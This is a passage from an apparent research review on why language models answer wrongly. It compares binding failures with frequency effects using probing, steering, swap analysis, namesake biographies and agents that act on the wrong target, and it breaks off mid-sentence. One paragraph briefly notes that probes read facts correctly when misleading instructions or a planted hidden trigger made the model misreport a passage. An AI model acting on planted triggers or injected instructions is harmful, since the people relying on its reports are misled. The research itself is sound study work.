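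In an invented example, a small model answers 10% of rare questions correctly, gives the popular answer to 30%, and gives an unrelated answer to the other 60%. For a larger model, the figures are 45%, 50% and 5%. If their recall rates for popular questions are 80% and 100%, R rises from 0.375 to 0.5, even though the larger model recalls more than four times as many rare facts. The larger model makes fewer errors overall, but more of its errors are the popular answer.

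This does not fully resolve the conflict. In many of the 2024 experiments with artificial statements, R was above 90%, which leaves little room for better recall of rare facts. The trend with model size in those experiments was also uneven. Averaged over four ratios, Zhang and colleagues found rates between 77% and 79% for Pythia models with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and 82% for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. At a ratio of 100 to 1, the smallest model had a higher rate than the largest (96% against 93%). Comparisons with larger models from other families also involve differences in design.

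Overshadowing also depends on the stage of training. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, measured it after each pass through the training data, in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The relative rate climbed to nearly 100% and then fell. Larger models both peaked and recovered sooner. At first, the popular statements accounted for most of the training loss, so the models learned those. After that, the rare statements made up more of the remaining loss, and training began to correct the models' errors on them.

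A larger model can therefore overshadow more than a smaller one early in training and less later on. It is unclear why the models used to derive the law did not recover in the same way, since Zhang and colleagues report training them until they converged. The evidence supports the narrower claim that larger models learn dominant patterns faster, which can hurt their accuracy on rare facts until they have trained enough to learn the exceptions.

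### The reply from the binding side

A binding theorist can accept that frequency affects errors, but argue that the fault begins with a weak link to the right attribute and that frequency then determines which wrong attribute the model gives. In the additive account of recall, for example, a general preference for Paris causes an error only when the signal from Thailand is weak.

Some evidence suggests that neither fame nor ignorance fully explains the errors. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 descriptions that each fitted two similar scientists except for one fact, which was true of only one of them. Models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek families had to choose between the two names, and chose wrongly in 2.5% to 37% of cases, depending on the model and how much it reasoned first.

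The researchers also asked about the decisive fact separately for each scientist. When the models chose the wrong person, they had already answered both questions correctly in 36% to 80% of cases and both incorrectly in at most 5.5%. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, six of the eight model settings produced no errors. The models could compare two profiles in the prompt, so most of the difficulty was in retrieving the facts and applying them together.

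In every setting, the models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, so a preference for fame alone does not explain the errors either. With more reasoning, GPT-5.2 was wrong in 8.2% of those cases and 13.5% of the others. Hu and colleagues suggest that the misleading associations are more specific, such as one between a person and an award. They could not check this in the training data of closed models, and they estimated fame only from Wikipedia pages.

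Tong and colleagues looked for such associations on the same kind of question. They asked a model to describe both scientists and compared how often it mentioned words from the question, such as the name of an award. The average difference in frequency between the two scientists was similar for questions the model had answered wrongly (0.34) and correctly (0.32), so a strong association is not enough to cause an error. Keywords conflicted slightly more often when the answer was wrong, with 19.3% of pairs favouring opposite scientists, compared with 13.7% when it was correct.

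These results are consistent with the binding theorist's reply, but they do not prove it. Saying that the link was weak may be another way of saying that the model saw the fact less often. And if every suppressed fact counts as an unused link, overshadowing is a kind of binding failure by definition. The dispute is more than verbal only if the binding view predicts errors that frequency and exposure do not.

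### Tests that would separate the explanations

Artificial facts make such predictions possible, because an experimenter can control how often each one appears. The explanations differ most clearly in three cases.

| Test | Frequent associations | Weak knowledge | Failed links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pairing appears equally often | No wrong attribute has an advantage | Errors disappear once the model has seen each fact enough | Errors can persist between entities the model represents similarly |
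| All facts appear more often, in the same ratio | Little change if only the ratio matters | Fewer errors | Depends on whether practice separates the entities |
| One entity is much more common than another | The common entity's attribute goes to the rare one, but seldom the reverse | Errors mainly concern the rare entity | The two can exchange attributes |

The first test is the most direct, but the experiments behind the law did not include it when they varied popularity, because their lowest ratio was 2 to 1. A balanced test would also need names that do not predict attributes, and it would have to use each attribute equally often so that a common word such as "Paris" has no advantage of its own. For facts in a prompt, if every trial uses new pairings and a model still gives one entity another's attribute more often than chance, overshadowing by a stored pair cannot be the reason.

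## Whether the model holds the right link when it answers wrongly

The rival explanations also differ on whether a model holds the right link when it answers wrongly. If the link can be recovered from the model, the model formed it but failed to use it. If the link is absent, the model never formed it or lost it, or, for a fact it should have known from training, never learned it. A recoverable link is therefore evidence against weak knowledge as the cause of the error. It is also evidence against frequent associations if the pairs are arbitrary, but with familiar pairs a strong association could outweigh an intact link.

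Showing that a model lacks a link is harder than showing that it has one. A probe at the end of a question can detect only information the model has already moved to that position, so the link may still be present at earlier tokens even when the probe fails to find it.

### Reading the right answer on wrong trials

Ravulapalli and colleagues tested this with their lists of eight noun–action pairs, drawn at random for every trial. For the trials that a model got wrong, they counted how often a probe at the last token of the question identified the right action. On average, the probe was right on about 32% of these trials, 19.6 percentage points above the 12.5% expected from guessing among the eight listed actions. The average covers 14 of the 16 models because the other two made too few errors for a reliable estimate.

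The probe's accuracy on errors varied widely between models. It was right on 65% of errors by OPT-1.3B and 64% by Pythia-1.4B, but on only 14% by DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and 8% by Pythia-410M. It tended to be right on a larger share of errors by models that did better on the task (a rank correlation of 0.63). If the probe either reads the link or guesses among the eight actions on each error, its average accuracy of 32% means that it could read the link at the last token on only about 22% of errors.

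A probe might also do well without reading any link, for example by naming the most recent action in the list. To check, the researchers kept the list fixed and asked about each of the eight nouns in turn. A probe that relied only on the list would give the same answer every time and be right once in eight. Across the 16 models, the probe was right about 50% of the time, 37 points above that baseline, so its answer depended on which noun the question named. Accuracy again varied widely between models, from 11% to 98%. This control was not limited to errors, so it shows what the probe reads in general but not what it read on each wrong trial.

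The result was replicated in a second implementation, with four pairs and no filler, on eight more models. When these models answered wrongly, the probe was still right 47–80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Four of the models were also tested with the control, in which the question was changed to ask about a different noun. After the change, the probe predicted the new noun's action 73–87% of the time and the old noun's action 10–13% of the time.

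These readings come from the end of the question, so by then the model had retrieved the right action, alone or along with others. A misread tag or a blurred position would disrupt that retrieval, so errors where the probe can still read the right action seem to arise later, when the model chooses among the items it has retrieved. The conflict is often visible in the output too. Disagreement between the probe and the model's answer predicted errors better than the model's confidence did, but not clearly better than a simple measure of how widely the model spread its probabilities.

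### Steering toward the decoded answer

To test whether the decoded answer could correct the output, Ravulapalli and colleagues changed the vector h at the last token to

h′ = h + α‖h‖u

where u is a vector of length one that points from the average vector for the action the model named to the average for the action the probe named. The strength α was 0.5. When the probe and the model agreed, the researchers changed nothing. The method never used the right answer. This experiment had six pairs and 256 tokens of code-like filler, so its accuracies are not comparable with the earlier ones.

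| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors corrected | Correct answers kept | Errors corrected using the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32% | 75% | 67% | 93% | 94% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32% | 69% | 65% | 79% | 88% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 49% | 76% | 63% | 89% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36% | 47% | 29% | 79% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% | 42% | 31% | 64% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 25% | 29% | 10% | 86% | 18% |
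| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 89% | 91% | 38% | 97% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89% | 90% | 52% | 94% | 100% |

Steering raised accuracy in all eight models, by 16.8 percentage points on average. Random changes of the same size corrected only 2–18% of errors. But steering also made correct answers wrong whenever the probe was wrong, and Qwen2.5-1.5B lost more than a third of its correct answers this way.

The last column, in which the researchers steered toward the right answer instead of the probe's, helps explain the weak results. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, steering toward the right answer corrected 94% of errors, so the probe was the main problem. In DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, it corrected only 18%, so changing the vector at that layer did little to change the output. The second implementation had the same problem in four small models from outside the Pythia family, where steering toward the probe's answer corrected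 at most 19% of errors and steering toward the right answer corrected only 13–38%.

Steering provides only limited evidence about unused links. The researchers read an answer out of the model and then pushed the model toward it, which would work just as well with an answer from any other source. The gains confirm that the probe's reading is accurate enough to be useful, but not that the model would normally use the same information. It might not, since Qwen3-32B has a record of the previous character that it doesn't use. The gains also don't explain why the model failed. The researchers tested one possible cause, that later layers respond less to the relevant direction on wrong trials, and found no such drop.

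The researchers also put the decoded pair back into the prompt just before the question. Accuracy rose by 20.5 points on average over six models, although it fell by 5 points in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct. The largest gain was in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, from 28% to 69%. For accuracy to rise that much, the restated pairs must have corrected at least 57% of the model's errors, but in the main experiment the probe decoded the right action on only 14% of its errors. These two results are hard to reconcile, and the researchers did not keep trial-by-trial records of the experiment with restated pairs.

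The probe was right on far fewer of the model's errors when a later instruction had replaced the action (31% on Pythia-1.4B) or when the action applied only within a stated part of the text (28%). Ravulapalli and colleagues describe both figures as near the guessing baseline. For replaced actions, the model probably had not carried out the update. It is less likely that the probe was applied in the wrong place, because Tang and colleagues could read the updated contents of the box in the question from the last token.

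### Wrong candidates and restated pairs

A model can also fail before it chooses between attributes, by not giving the right kind of answer. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) use two logit differences to separate this failure from choosing the wrong attribute. They treat about 50 single-token words as candidate answers.

gate gap = highest logit of any candidate − highest logit of any other token

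value gap = logit of the right candidate − highest logit of any other candidate

If the gate gap is negative, the model outputs something other than a candidate, such as punctuation. If the gate gap is positive but the value gap is negative, the model outputs the wrong candidate.

In one task, the prompt set KEY1 to "apple" and later KEY2 to "banana", with filler after each, and asked for KEY1. In a harder task, one key received three values in turn and the question asked for the first. Qwen2.5-3B did very badly on both. In the two-key task, about 65% of its errors were wrong candidates with 256 tokens of filler, and 97% were with 512.

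These shares depend heavily on the filler, where the researchers had inserted the wrong value 12 times. When the filler repeated a single neutral token, wrong candidates made up only 21% and 1% of errors, and the model mostly failed to start an answer. Another variant had only one key, so the model had no second link to confuse it with, but the filler still repeated a wrong word. With 256 tokens of filler, the right value outscored every other candidate 91% of the time, but the model output it only 24% of the time. When the right value scored highest but the model did not output it, the model had the right answer available and the error had nothing to do with binding.

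On the wrong-candidate errors in the two-key task, a probe at the last layer predicted the right value 74% of the time with 256 tokens and 39% with 512. In the three-value task, the figures were 35% and 12%. Karim and colleagues compare these accuracies with a chance level of 2%, which is too low because the prompt assigns only two values and the question is always about the first key. A probe could learn to predict the value that came first, or the one the filler does not repeat, without using any link to KEY1. The experiment needed a control like that of Ravulapalli and colleagues, who changed only the noun in the question.

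The researchers also copied internal outputs from runs with harmless filler into runs that failed. Attention outputs from late layers often moved the failing run toward the right answer, while feed-forward outputs from some late layers moved it further away. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, for example, copying one attention layer's output closed 18% of the gap between the two runs, and copying the last feed-forward layer's output widened it by 20%. These results fit a fault in attention better than they fit the paper's conclusion that late feed-forward layers corrupt the link. If copying in the successful run's feed-forward output widens the gap, then the failing run's own output at that layer favoured the right answer more, so that layer is unlikely to have caused the failure.

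When Karim and colleagues repeated the correct assignment every 128 tokens in the filler before the question, Qwen2.5-3B went from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400 in the two-key task with 1,024 tokens. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct went from 0% to 85% with 2,048 tokens, but Llama stayed near zero in the three-value task at that length. They attribute this to the model failing to start an answer.

Restating the pair does not establish that the model had held the original link, because it would help just as much if the link were gone. The paper's own measure makes this clear. It defines

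routing efficiency = I(V; Y) / I(V; H)

where V is the right value, H the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, Y its choice among the candidates, and I the information that one gives about the other. A low ratio means that the state contains the answer but the output does not reflect it. Restating the pair raises I(V; H), the information available, which is a different remedy from making better use of what was already there. The researchers also describe controls that restate an irrelevant or wrong pair, but they give no results for them.

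Restating also helps for reasons other than distance. In a more natural task about notes, restating improved Gemma-2-9b-it from 33% to 100% even without filler. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained much less, improving from 43% to 60% with 2,048 tokens of filler.

### Reading links from the passage itself

The results of probing at the end of a question depend on what the model has retrieved. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) instead looked for the links where the text states them, in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*. From a passage such as "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", their method extracts a list of who has which job.

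1. At each token, simple probes identify the name, country, job or food represented there, if any.
2. For each attribute, the method compares its tag with the tag at every name, and pairs it with the name that matches best.

The second step requires knowing which directions in the vectors carry the tags. To find them, the researchers moved the tags of two pairs to their midpoint, which left the model guessing between the two answers. They then shifted a name's vector by x and an attribute's vector by y, made the opposite shifts to the other pair, and measured the average probability of the right answers, F(x, y). Shifting only one side should leave F at 0.5. Directions that raise F when the two sides shift together must carry the link, and the second derivative

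H = ∂²F / ∂x∂y

identifies them. This avoids one weakness of ordinary probes, because the method selects directions by their effect on the model's answers.

The researchers trained the probes on simple sentences about two people and tested them on Tulu-2-13b. The probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations, where their score for matching the true facts was within 10% of the score from asking the model directly. The facts the probes extracted were more accurate than the model's answers in three further settings where the model often misreported the passage: when the text contained misleading instructions, when training had planted a hidden trigger, and when gender stereotypes influenced the answer.

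This is good evidence that a model can hold the right link and still answer wrongly. But in each setting, something other than the link pushed the model toward a wrong answer. The gender results even support the rival view, since a stereotype is a frequent association and here it apparently overrode an intact link. Feng and colleagues did not examine errors that arise without such an influence, and passages about two people would produce few of them.

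### Tables and graphs

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, locate the more consistent failure in the feed-forward layers, which they believe fail to incorporate the facts supplied in the prompt. They gave Llama-2-7b-chat 5,000 questions about films. Each question came with 20 facts, including the one needed to answer it, written as triples such as "Conspiracy release_year 2001".

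The study scores each answer in two ways. The attention score is the model's attention to the facts that directly connect the question to the answer, minus its attention to everything else. The grounding score is the similarity between the model's vectors at the answer and the closest supplied fact. The researchers split the answers at the median of each score and compared error rates between the two halves, then did the same for questions that required two facts and for questions about tables.

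| Attention to the direct connection | Grounding | Errors, one fact | Errors, two facts | Errors, tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 5% | 15% | 81% |
| Low | Low | 22% | 18% | 88% |
| High | High | 10% | 36% | 84% |
| High | Low | 11% | 54% | 86% |

Answers with low grounding were wrong more often, whether or not attention was concentrated. Among these low-grounding answers, those with concentrated attention were wrong less often on one-fact questions but much more often on two-fact questions. The paper's conclusion is based on this pattern, but some of the differences are tiny. On the one-fact questions, correctness correlated only weakly with the grounding score (0.15) and hardly at all with the attention score (−0.05).

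The grounding score also cannot isolate the contribution of the feed-forward layers, because it comes from the residual stream near the end of the network, which includes the contributions of attention too. Li and colleagues note that their analysis is observational, so whatever caused the error might also have caused the low grounding.

The larger problem for binding is that the study did not sort its wrong answers by type. A model that gave one film's release year to another would have taken the year from a supplied fact, so its answer could still score well on similarity to the closest supplied fact. Low grounding may therefore be more typical of answers that come from outside the prompt. If so, the study mostly describes a different kind of error and does not conflict with the evidence for unused links.

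### Errors that steering did not correct

Ravulapalli and colleagues cite two studies in which probes detected errors that steering failed to correct. In *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026), seven models with up to 7 billion parameters answered 500 trivia questions. The researchers found the direction that separated right answers from wrong ones and steered the models along it at six strengths. No wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

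Roy and colleagues suggest that the direction may accompany errors without causing them, or that the push was badly calibrated. A simpler explanation is that a direction separating right answers from wrong ones in general does not specify which answer is right, such as "Bangkok" instead of "Paris". Ravulapalli and colleagues, by contrast, chose a new target for every trial. Many of the trivia facts may also have been missing from the models, whose accuracy ranged from 10% to 64%. The failure to correct the wrong answers is therefore weak evidence about links that a model does hold.

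The second study, *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical messages, 144 of which described an emergency. The model recognised 65 of these, while a probe on its internal vectors separated emergencies from routine cases almost perfectly (0.98, where 0.5 is chance). The best steering based on this approach corrected 19 of the 79 missed cases but made 4 of the 65 correct answers wrong. At a lower strength it corrected 5, while steering in a random direction corrected 7.

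The probe's score probably overstates what the model had recognised. Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 emergencies for the study, while 188 of the 256 routine cases were real patients' messages. A classifier that only told these two sources apart would score about 0.83. Detecting an emergency also involves judging a whole message and does not require the model to recover a particular pair. Basu and colleagues give good reason not to assume that a model can easily use the information a probe can read from it, but neither study tested binding.

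### Stored facts that models fail to recall

A model that answers wrongly about a fact from its training may still have stored that fact. Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest models had stored nearly all the facts tested but could not directly recall about three in ten. Smaller models more often lacked the fact. As Gemma 3 models increased in size from 1 to 27 billion parameters, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% to 23%, while the share stored but not recalled rose to as much as 40% when the models answered without reasoning.

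Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from how the two are defined. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests, but as recallable only if it passes all four questions. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each test and each question, it would pass at least one of the two tests 99% of the time but all four questions only 66% of the time, even though all were equally hard. Real results on the same fact are not independent, so the effect should be smaller, but the size of the gap still does not directly measure lost access.

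The effect of reasoning is better evidence that the models had trouble accessing facts they had stored. In models trained to reason, it recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but not recalled, compared with at most 20% of those they had not stored. Their answers also became more consistent across repeated attempts, so the improvement did not come from more varied guesses. Calderon and colleagues consider better recall a more likely explanation than inference from related facts, because the questions were simple.

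A model can fail to recall a fact without having linked it wrongly. One of the paper's examples asks which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (the answer is Oasis). A model that has stored this fact might decline to answer, name a more famous band, or name one that first played at another club. Only the last answer would be the recombination error that a confused link predicts, and even that could be a guess. The main analysis graded answers as right or wrong but did not sort the wrong ones into these types.

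The model may also answer wrongly without confusing the link, because the question fails to activate the information it holds about the club or because it gives a strongly associated answer instead, as in the errors that Cheang and colleagues traced to the subject.

To find misbinding among these failures, researchers would need open models and facts that pass the storage test. They could then probe for the right attribute on questions the model gets wrong, and change only the entity in the question to check that the probe's output changes with it.

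## Whether wrong answers are swaps or guesses

Wrong answers also provide evidence of their cause, which researchers can collect without access to a model's internal vectors. In a true swap, the model has linked or retrieved the wrong pair, but a guess can also match another entity's value by chance. A count of apparent swaps is therefore hard to interpret without an estimate of how many guesses would match this way.

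That estimate is easy to make for the eight-item lists used by Ravulapalli and colleagues. A model that chose its wrong answers at random from the pool of 25 actions would name another listed action in 7 of 24 errors, or 29%. If the observed figure were 70%, at least 58% of the errors would have to come from some process that favours listed actions, since x + 0.29(1 − x) = 0.70 gives x = 0.58.

Guessing could also produce errors that look like swaps. A model that remembers the eight actions but none of the pairings will always choose from the list, so it will be right one time in eight, and every error will look like a swap. The smallest model in the study, Pythia-410M, may have been close to this state, since its 11% accuracy was close to one in eight. If it had stored no pairings, that accuracy would mean it chose a listed action 87% of the time, and about 86% of its errors would look like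 swaps. The paper does not report what share of any model's errors looked like swaps.

A swap should leave a more specific pattern. If a model has exchanged two nouns' actions, it will give each noun the other's action when asked about them in separate runs. After one such error, a model that guesses at random among the eight actions would complete the exchange only one time in eight. A misread tag can affect just one of the two answers, so the lack of an exchange does not rule out misbinding. The wrong answer should also stay the same when the experimenter rewords the question. A model that always gives the last action in the list would also repeat its answer, but it would give the same one for every noun.

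A blurred positional signal predicts errors near the right list position, but such errors are weaker evidence against guessing. In a list of n items, a random choice among the wrong ones would pick an item next to the right one 2/n of the time on average across positions, or 25% for eight items. A higher rate shows that the model had approximate information about the position, but it could still have chosen at random among the nearby items.

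### Old values in place of current ones

In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) sorted thousands of wrong answers by where the wrong value came from. They gave 54 language models a stream of updates to 46 categories, in which "visual art: impressionism" might appear early and "visual art: baroque" later. Each category received between 3 and 300 values. Given the same stream, the models had to give either the first or the latest value for each category.

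| Type of error | First value requested | Latest value requested |
|---|---|---|
| No value given | 50.8% | 42.5% |
| Another value of the same category | 46.0% | 56.1% |
| A value of a different category | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| A value absent from the stream | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| A nearly correct value | 1.8% | 0.7% |

The models almost never invented a value, so the wrong values must have come mostly from the prompt. Each category had a pool of 478 to 624 real examples. Even with 300 of them in the prompt, choosing at random from the pool would have produced a value absent from the prompt in 37–52% of wrong answers.

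The wrong answers seldom came from another category, but this is little evidence of how often models swap attributes between entities. A harpsichord is not a kind of visual art, so a model could reject it without remembering any link between categories and values. If the categories had been 46 people and the values the cities they lived in, a model could not have ruled out a swap from the values alone.

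The usual error was to return another value from the right category, which Chattaraj and Raj call a same-key intrusion. The model kept the link between the value and its category but lost the value's place in the order of updates. This error resembles reporting what a box contained before a swap.

Some of these intrusions look like guesses. When each category had three values, the intruding value had an average position of 0.72 if the question was about the first value and 0.12 if it was about the latest. Chattaraj and Raj interpret this as evidence of two opposite biases, but guessing would also separate the averages, because the right answer cannot be an intrusion. If the three values have positions 0, 0.5 and 1, choosing at random between the two wrong ones gives averages of 0.75 and 0.25. Only the errors about the latest value differ much from this, and they lean toward the first value.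 With more updates, both averages moved toward the middle of the sequence, as they would if models picked at random from many values.

The models' accuracy is consistent with that pull. Accuracy started at about 94% for questions about either the first or the latest value in a category, and fell to 25% for the first and 3% for the latest when each category had 300 values. The error counts combine all models and stream lengths, so they mostly describe weaker models and longer streams.

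### Neighbouring objects and other speakers

When the possible answers are all in view, even guesses look like swaps. In a shell game, a ball lies under one of several cups that then change places. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) reports that most models found the ball when the cups did not move, did much worse after one swap, and soon fell to the level of random guessing. All the cups are in the video, so a model that has lost track of the ball still names a real cup. Two Gemini 3 models gave wrong answers that looked like misbindings but came from fabricated events. When no cups moved in the video, they often described a long series of swaps and then named the wrong cup.

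*InstaBind-Lite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested seven vision-language models on photographs of three to six similar things, such as a row of cars. It counted a wrong answer as misbinding if the answer gave the colour or position of another object in the group. The five open models misbound on 19.8% of all questions on average, and the two commercial models on 7.6%. In every model except Gemini 3.5 Flash, misbinding was more common than answers that matched nothing in the group.

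Questions about position inflate this count, because a model that guesses wrong about where the red car is in a row of three will almost always name another car's position. Questions about colour are more informative, because a wrong guess can name a colour that no object in the group has. The following percentages are shares of the 4,261 colour questions.

| Model | All wrong answers | Another object's colour, full image | Another object's colour, cropped image |
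|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52% | 34% | 15% |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 38% | 22% | 11% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 36% | 21% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 15% | 13% |
| InternVL3-8B | 30% | 14% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29% | 7% | 9% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 26% | 9% | 10% |

For the last column, Xu and colleagues cropped each image to the object being asked about, with a narrow margin, and asked for its colour. The crop removes most of the neighbouring object, so a model that still answers with the neighbour's colour has probably misidentified the colour of the remaining object. The column is therefore a rough estimate of how many apparent misbindings can occur without a competing object.

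For LLaVA-1.5, cropping removed more than half of the apparent misbindings, which suggests that the other objects caused many of them. Cropping hardly helped Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, and the two commercial models did slightly worse with it. For these four models, the comparison provides little evidence that the errors came from linking colours to the wrong objects. The comparison isn't decisive, because cropping also removes context, changes the object's scale and requires a differently worded question.

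Xu and colleagues place more weight on another result, that about 81% of misbindings involved the object next to the right one. They treat this as evidence against guessing but do not calculate a chance rate. Most of their groups contain only three objects, and the 2/n rule gives a chance rate of about 60% across all the groups, so the observed rate is only about 20 percentage points above chance. Miscounting would also produce a preference for neighbours, since a model that mistakes the second car for the third may report the second car's colour correctly. Models also make more binding errors when objects share features, as *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) also found. This is harder to explain by guessing, because random assignments are more often right when objects share features.

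Similar errors occur with voices. *VoxMem* (Sethu, Holden and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 audio models on long histories in which one assistant talks to several people. In one example, a user asks what they said earlier about replacing a lamp. Another user also discussed replacing a lamp but gave different details, so the model has to match the voice in the question to the right conversation. A language model classified 48% of the errors on speaker questions as binding failures, in which the audio model assigned facts to the wrong speaker.

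A model that cannot tell the voices apart might pick either conversation. The benchmark also includes questions from which the researchers removed the evidence needed to answer, such as the link between a fact and the asker's voice. On speaker questions of this kind, the models identified the question as unanswerable only 16% of the time. They evidently tend to answer even without a link to retrieve, so some of the 48% may be guesses.

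### Biographies that merge namesakes

In longer texts, the usual checks can miss wrongly joined facts. Chiang and Lee (2024) demonstrated this in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* with models that are now old. They collected 500 names shared by several people on Wikipedia, gave each model five retrieved passages related to a name and asked for a biography. Llama-2-13b-chat wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. A swimmer of that name was born in 1936, and a man in American football with the same name died in 1970, but the text reads as the life of one person.

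A common way to score such texts, called FActScore, splits a text into short claims and checks each one separately. If A is the set of claims, the score is

FActScore = (number of claims in A that the source supports) / |A|

Each claim in the false Hanley biography has support on one of the two men's Wikipedia pages, so the biography scores 100%. Chiang and Lee's alternative, D-FActScore, also takes into account whom each claim appears to be about.

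1. Put claims in the same group if a reader with no other knowledge would take them to describe the same person.
2. For each group Aᵢ, find the real person who fits it best.
3. Check the claims in that group only against that person's page, Cᵢ.

The score is then

D-FActScore = (1/|A|) Σᵢ (number of claims in Aᵢ that Cᵢ supports)

One biography of the explorer John Hemming included one namesake's schooling and another's physics degree. It scored 100% on FActScore but 71% on D-FActScore.

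Human annotators applied both measures to 100 biographies from each of three models.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 6.2 points |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% | 8.7 points |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 16.4 points |

The difference is roughly the share of claims that are true of a namesake but not of the person the biography seems to describe. An automatic version of the measure ranked the models in the same order but gave smaller differences, such as 8.9 points for Llama-2.

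These errors are unlikely to be guesses, because invented dates and degrees would rarely match a namesake's page, and the models had the right details in the passages. Fame does not seem to determine whom a model writes about. When the passages covered several people and the biography described only one, that person was the most viewed on Wikipedia in just 45–55% of cases.

But the models may have merged different people into one rather than swapped facts between them. A model that takes the two Hanleys for one man can link every fact correctly to "Dick Hanley" and still write a false biography. The mistake then comes before binding, when the model decides how many people the passages describe. The annotators' counts support this explanation. Llama-2's texts drew on 1.7 people on average but appeared to describe only 1.0, while ChatGPT's drew on 2.3 and appeared to describe 2.2.

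Limited evidence suggests that more recent models can tell namesakes apart when given enough information from the sources. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) includes five pairs of records about different people from the Mongol world who have identical names. Because the names are identical, no model could separate any pair by name alone. With information from the historical sources, one model, Sol, correctly separated four pairs and abstained on the fifth.

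### Names that almost match a famous one

A model might also confuse an unknown person with someone famous whose name is nearly the same. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, changed the names of 995 public figures by a single edit each. Given only an altered name, Claude Sonnet 5.5 identified the famous person in 66% of cases, GPT-5.6 Luna in 79% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 95%.

The prompt included an instruction to report a known person if the model did not know the name given but it closely resembled that person's. A model that does so is suggesting a correction for a possible typing error, so these high figures do not mean that the models mistook one person for another.

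Another of Wang and Song's tasks is a better test of confusion. The models read a short text, for example about someone who likes long walks and keeps a vegetable garden, and had to label the person's occupation, age and country or reply that the text did not include them. With the altered names, GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the famous person's details in about 1% of cases, while the other two models never did. Even in those cases, Luna may have been correcting what it read as a misspelled name.

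When a text used the exact name of a famous person, GPT-5.6 Luna supplied the occupation it remembered for that person 17% of the time. Of the 359 details it supplied about occupation, age or country, 354 were true of the famous person. The model stopped doing this when reminded that the person in the text was not a famous namesake. It had apparently assumed that the name referred to the famous person, which is a reasonable reading of a text that says nothing else about identity. When the text gave details that contradicted the famous person's, none of the models gave the remembered ones instead. In these short texts, a link stated in the prompt was enough to override a strong association.

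Names that shared only a first name or surname with the famous person had no effect. This does not support the idea that similar names entangle stored facts, but the test could hardly have detected such an effect. The researchers had excluded notable people when choosing the comparison names, so a model would have few stored facts about them to confuse with the famous person's.

### Agents that act on the wrong target

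Confusion about which thing a name refers to has more direct consequences when a model can act. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* tested five models on 60 office tasks, using six methods of controlling the agent. With the four methods that required the agent to act, it chose the right tool but the wrong person, file or event in 24–26% of runs.

Ambiguity explains much but not all of this. The rates for each kind of task imply that agents acted on the wrong target 78 times in 300 runs when they acted directly.

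| Kind of task | Share of runs with the wrong target | Wrong-target actions |
|---|---|---|
| Only one plausible target | 0% | 0 |
| Similar documents, accounts or records | 0% | 0 |
| Shared personal names, or project names used in several systems | 20% | 13 |
| Target depends on a date or on which event is meant | 100% | 40 |
| No unique target | 100% | 25 |

The last row accounts for about a third of the errors. In those tasks the instruction did not identify a target, so the paper counted any action as wrong. These agents were not allowed to ask for clarification.

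The date-dependent tasks account for about half of the errors. The researchers judged that the agent could work out the target, but all five models chose the wrong one every time, typically a meeting about a launch instead of the launch event. Random guessing would occasionally have been right, so their agreement suggests that the models read the instruction the same way, and that the wording or the calendar entries led them to the wrong event. Their agreement is weak evidence that they formed the right link and then lost it.

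The remaining 13 errors, about 4% of runs, involve shared names and include emails to the wrong Alex. These are the most likely binding failures in the study, though a model could also choose the wrong Alex because it gave too little weight to the surrounding details.

Two other methods let the agent defer or ask for clarification, and wrong-target actions disappeared. But the share of tasks completed fell from 74% to 32% with one method and 26% with the other, because the agents also deferred or asked on many tasks that had a recoverable target.

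### Confabulation and semantic illusion

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* classifies errors by how they respond to rewording and changes in sampling settings, regardless of where the wrong value came from. Semantic illusions are errors that some rewording or setting corrects, while confabulations persist. Errors that are never corrected but sometimes give way to a reply such as "I don't know" are classed separately as expressed uncertainty.

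The researchers applied these labels to trivia questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly, using ten rewordings of each question.

| Instructions | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| Including one that allows "I don't know" | 64% | 4% | 32% |

Nearly all the confabulations changed to expressions of uncertainty when an instruction allowed them. This fits weak knowledge better than a firmly held false link, although one expression of doubt across all the attempts is enough to relabel a confabulation as uncertainty.

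Semantic illusions might seem to correspond to binding failures, since the model can reach the right fact but sometimes does not. The two divisions do not line up, however. Consider a model that remembers the eight actions in a list but none of the pairings, and guesses afresh each time. Its chance of being right at least once in ten attempts is

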